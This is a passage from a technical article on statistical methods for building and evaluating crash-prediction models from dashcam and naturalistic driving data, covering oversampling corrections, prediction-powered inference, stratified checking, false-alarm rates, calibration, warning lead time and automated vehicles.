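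This works if events in the same group have similar crash probabilities. Among the 100-Car events with a vehicle ahead, the crash rate was 1.3% when the driver reacted and 100% when the driver did not. A single weight of 3.6% for the whole group would be wrong for both kinds of event.

The weights also depend on how thorough the search for near-crashes was. The average weight would be 36% with the 2016 SHRP 2 counts, but about 18% with the 2024 counts.

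### Undoing the oversampling

Developers usually train on data with a far higher share of crashes than occurs in ordinary driving, so the model's probabilities come out too high. King and Zeng (2001) explain how to correct this in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*. They used 303,814 yearly observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of which involved a war. They recommend collecting every event but only a small random sample of non-events, and then adjusting the intercept, the constant term of the regression.

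The adjustment uses log-odds. The odds are the probability of a crash divided by the probability of no crash, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. If the true share of crashes is *τ* and their share of the training sample is *ȳ*, the correction is to subtract

ln[((1 − *τ*)/*τ*) × (*ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*))].

With a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sample that is half crashes, this is ln 9,999, or 9.21:

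| Model's output | Log-odds | Crash probability after subtracting 9.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.01% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.09% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98% |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 9.1% |

The order of the scenes doesn't change, so the correction helps only when somebody needs the probabilities themselves.

King and Zeng suggest that collecting more than two to five non-events per event is seldom worthwhile, because extra ones add little information. Nexar's experience with harmless hard braking suggests that extra non-events are worth collecting for a video model. A regression with a few variables needs only a rough picture of ordinary driving, but a video model has to learn many kinds of scene that look dangerous and aren't.

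However, the correction requires the non-events to be a random sample. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver-cancer patients at a local hospital with random healthy Americans. The patients not only have cancer but have also sought medical care. Dashcam datasets can have the reverse problem, where the non-events are the selected group. Nexar's normal clips came from cameras that had sensed a jolt, so they aren't a random sample of driving, and subtracting a constant can't correct for that.

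Having few crashes causes a separate bias, which makes the estimated probabilities too low. In the simplest case King and Zeng analyse, the log-odds are too low by about 0.5 divided by the number of events. This makes the probability about 0.5% too low with 100 crashes and 5% too low with 10, much less than the random error in both cases. *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) stresses that the problem is the number of events, not their rarity. By its rule of thumb, 20 events in 1,000 cases are too few, but 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty.

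The intercept correction fails if the positives are not crashes, because it changes every scene's odds by the same factor. Take the earlier example of a cut-in on a dry motorway and a stopped car beyond a wet bend, and suppose the two scenes are equally common. Crashes average 3 per 10,000 and all positives average 33, so correcting to the true crash rate divides both estimates by about 11:

| Scene | True crashes per 10,000 | Crashes and near-misses per 10,000 | Estimate after correction |
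|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 1 | 51 | 4.6 |
| Wet bend | 5 | 15 | 1.4 |

The average is now exactly right, but the estimate for the cut-in is more than four times too high and the estimate for the bend is less than a third of what it should be. A developer who checked only the total would miss both errors.

### Correcting predictions with a random sample

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a way to use a model's predictions without trusting them. It needs a large set of cases with predictions and a small random sample in which somebody has also checked the outcome. For an average, such as the share of clips that show a near-crash, the estimate is

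(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃ᵢ*) − (1/*n*) Σ (*f*(*Xᵢ*) − *Yᵢ*).

The first term is the average prediction over the *N* unchecked cases. The second is the model's average error over the *n* checked ones, where *Y* is the true outcome. Subtracting this error removes the bias, no matter how inaccurate the model is.

Suppose a fleet has a million clips and a model predicts that 4.0% show a near-crash. Reviewers check 2,000 random clips and find near-crashes in 2.6% of them, while the model's predictions for the same clips average 4.1%. The predictions are 1.5 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the fleet is 4.0% minus 1.5 points, or 2.5%. The reviewers' labels alone give a 95% interval of about ±0.7 points. If the model's errors have half the variance of the outcomes, the corrected estimate has an interval of about ±0.5 points, the same as if reviewers had checked 4,000 clips without the model.

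*Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that this method gave valid intervals. Treating predictions as outcomes gave valid intervals only in unrealistic cases, such as when the model predicted the average outcome exactly for every input. The proposal to count high-risk scenes as crashes is a cruder version of the same mistake.

The original method can be less precise than reviewing alone if the predictions are bad enough. A later version multiplies the predictions by a number *λ* in both terms. Setting *λ* to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the predictions out. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed *λ*, and that a suitable choice guarantees a variance no higher than reviewing alone.

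*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) describes two mistakes that would be easy to make with crash data. The first is to train the model on the checked cases, which makes its errors there look too small and the confidence interval too narrow. The second is to let the chance of a check depend on the unknown outcome, which biased the estimates from every method the paper tested, including using only the checked cases. The SHRP 2 reviewers started with the most violent sensor readings, so their confirmed events can't serve as the random sample.

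### Why the random sample needs strata

Crashes are so rare that a simple random sample usually contains none. If 1 case in 10,000 is a crash, 2,000 random checks would find no crash 82% of the time. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that the formulas for planning such studies become noticeably inaccurate with fewer than 20 checked cases.

The predictions don't help much either. The same paper gives a rule of thumb that a model reduces the number of checks needed by about *R*², the share of the variation in outcomes that it explains. For a well-calibrated model of a rare event, *R*² is roughly the average probability the model assigned to the cases that ended in a crash. In the billion-moment example, the model assigned a probability of 0.5% to half the crashes and almost zero to the others, so it would save only about 0.25% of the checks.

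Stratified sampling divides the cases into groups and samples each group separately. The best allocation makes the number of cases checked in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. Singh (2026) derives this rule for estimating a model's error on rare events in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*. Singh also shows that picking "representative" cases by clustering does not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

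Here is how the rule would divide 2,000 checks among a million clips, with invented numbers:

| Group | Clips | Real events | Clips to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High model score | 10,000 | 500 | 554 |
| Hard braking, low score | 90,000 | 90 | 723 |
| Neither | 900,000 | 9 | 723 |

There are 599 real events. The standard error of the estimated total would be about 550 with a simple random sample and about 175 with the stratified sample. Hard braking is useful because it identifies a group in which the model may have missed something.

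The last group remains a problem because in practice nobody knows that it contains only nine events. Reviewers who checked 723 of its clips would almost certainly find none, but the whole group could still contain as many as 3,700. Searching claims and airbag records for crashes in this group takes much less work than reviewing clips.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, vary the chance that each case is checked. A clip with a 1 in 100 chance of being checked counts 100 times in the correction for the model's errors. In tests on survey, census and protein data, checking cases more often where the model was uncertain sometimes reduced the number of checks by over 80%. But if a model confidently missed a crash, that clip would have a tiny chance of being checked and an enormous weight if it was, so a developer should set a minimum chance for every clip.

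A hard threshold on the model's risk score gives scenes below it no chance of selection, and weighting the selected scenes cannot correct for the missing ones.

### Holding out real crashes

Even after these corrections, a predictor must be tested on crashes that played no part in building it to show that it works. The developer must keep those crashes out of the training data and out of every earlier decision, such as setting triggers, choosing near-misses or estimating weights. Holding out all the clips from a given car or place is safer than holding out single clips, since the model might otherwise recognise a dashboard or junction from its training data.

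Studies should report results for crashes and near-crashes separately, because near-crashes usually dominate a combined score. Li, Zhong and colleagues provide some evidence that this matters. At 90% recall, the emergency index's precision fell from 97% on the 100-Car crashes and near-crashes to 70% on the SHRP 2 crashes, and time advantage's fell from 98% to 76%. Both are fixed formulas, so overfitting can't explain the fall. Two-dimensional time to collision had 99% precision at 80% recall on the 100-Car events, but apparently never reached 80% recall on the SHRP 2 crashes. GSSM's precision fell only from 97% to 94%.

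The two studies also used different equipment in different places, so leaving out near-crashes may not account for all of the change. A better comparison would report crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2 side by side.

Chen and colleagues' drone footage from Nanjing avoids one weakness of naturalistic data, because a drone films traffic whether or not a driver reacts. But the test set had only 30 crashes. A system that predicted 27 of them would have a recall of 90%, with a 95% interval from about 74% to 97%. Even with 110 crashes, the interval for the same recall would run from 83% to 94%, which is too wide to distinguish many competing systems.

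### False alarms when crashes are rare

Suppose a system detects 90% of crashes, raises a false alarm in 1% of safe cases, and faces one crash in every 10,000 cases. In a million cases, there are 100 crashes and the system detects 90 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms among the 999,900 safe cases. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.9%.

On a test set that was half crashes, the same system would have a precision of 99%. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes a large difference on the road:

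| False alarms among safe cases | Precision at 1 crash in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90% |

Accuracy, the share of all cases a system gets right, is not a useful measure here. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) points out that a model that always predicts the common outcome is right almost every time. In this example, a system that never warned would have an accuracy of 99.99%, higher than the 99.0% of the system that detects 90% of crashes.

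The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a case. A rate of 1% means one needless warning every 100 trips if each case is a trip, which most drivers could tolerate, but 36 an hour if each case is a second of driving. False alarms per hour or per thousand miles would be much easier to compare between systems.

Some of the 9,999 alarms may have come during near-misses, when a warning would have been welcome. Sorting the alarms by whether they came during crashes, near-misses or ordinary driving would show how many were needless, provided the ordinary driving is a random sample.

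### Calibration

A highway agency or insurer needs probabilities that match how often crashes happen. To check this, an analyst groups moments with similar predictions and compares the expected number of crashes with the actual number. If 100,000 moments have a predicted probability of 0.1% each, about 100 should end in a crash. If only 40 do, the predictions are 2.5 times the actual rate.

Each group needs enough crashes for a meaningful comparison, however many safe moments it contains. The groups should also separate different kinds of scene. The corrected model of the cut-in and the wet bend would match the overall total but not the total for either scene.

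A ranking model's scores aren't probabilities, so they need to be converted first. An analyst can do this by fitting a curve from scores to crash frequency, using held-out crashes and a random sample of ordinary driving. The curve can correct the level of the scores, but it can't fix the order of two scenes that the model ranks wrongly.

### Lead time

A warning is useful only if the driver has time to act on it. *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning* (2025) reports an average warning time of 2.8 seconds, and at least 1.8 seconds in 95% of dangerous situations. The paper compares this with an average reaction time of 1.5 seconds. With 1.8 seconds of warning, an average driver would have 0.3 seconds left after reacting, enough to slow by about 2.4 m/s with hard braking.

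How useful a warning is depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. BADAS-2.0's average lead of 1.31 seconds gives a driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds some time to brake, but a driver who takes 1.5 seconds would crash before reacting. An automatic braking system doesn't have this delay, so it could use a warning that comes too late for a person.

A system can warn earlier by warning about everything, so earlier warnings are not always better. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) discourages this in its tests of video assistants on Nexar clips. It allows the assistant only one warning per video and sets the target time for that warning at the earliest moment when the risk is reliably identifiable. In one example, the target is 18.3 seconds into the clip.

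For a system on the road, a more useful measure would be the share of held-out crashes it warned of at least, say, two seconds ahead, at a fixed number of false alarms per hour. This would count missed crashes against the system, which average lead time does not.

### Other regions and road users

A predictor that passes these tests in one place may still fail in another. If a new region has half the crash rate but is otherwise the same, subtracting ln 2, or 0.69, from the log-odds is enough to correct the predictions. But regions can also differ in how near-misses relate to crashes. Google's coefficient for hard braking was more than ten times as large in Virginia as in California, and adding or subtracting a constant cannot correct for that.

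Some differences are only in the mix of situations, such as more rain or more motorway driving. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends the method to measures such as the AUC and to three kinds of shift in the mix of inputs. An analyst could use this extension to estimate how well a predictor would do in a wetter region, but would still need real outcomes for that kind of driving. Such outcomes can be scarce; Californian data, for example, contain few crashes on ice.

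Tests should report results separately for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists for the same reason. Jiao and colleagues' test included so few events involving pedestrians, cyclists or animals that a system could miss all of them and lose only about one percentage point of recall. Cyclists can also fall without a collision, and measures of closeness to other road users won't detect those falls.

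### Automated vehicles

A ratio of near-misses to crashes measured in human drivers could be a poor predictor of an automated vehicle's crashes. People often crash because they react late or not at all. Software doesn't get drowsy or look at a phone, but it can fail to detect an object or misjudge where the object is going. A car that hasn't detected a pedestrian won't brake for them, and its log may contain no sign of a near-miss. To find such events, a developer would need a record that doesn't depend on the driving software, such as footage from a roadside camera or a later analysis of the raw sensor data.

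The types of crash may differ too. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) describes a study of 114 automated-vehicle crashes in which the most common scenarios were rear-end collisions at junctions and crashes around a handover started by the driver. A predictor that monitors only the road ahead will miss the danger when another driver hits an automated car from behind. For these crashes, the most relevant near-misses are those of the human drivers following the automated car.

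Human operators also interrupt near-misses by taking control. The same paper cites research that found manual takeovers more common when the vehicle had been interacting with a transit vehicle, such as a bus, shortly before a collision. A takeover might have prevented a crash, or the software might have handled the situation safely without it, and the recording alone can't show which.

Li, Shahane and colleagues mention a framework for assessing automated driving through "leading measures", proxies for driving behaviour that correlate with safety outcomes. Hard braking could be one, but a software update that makes the car brake earlier and more gently could halve the rate of hard braking without reducing crashes caused by undetected objects.

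The ratio of near-misses to crashes would therefore need rechecking for each major version. If a fleet had one crash per million miles and drove three million miles between updates, each version would have about three crashes, and its crash rate would have a relative error of 58%. Combining versions would reduce the error, but only if the ratio stayed about the same across updates.
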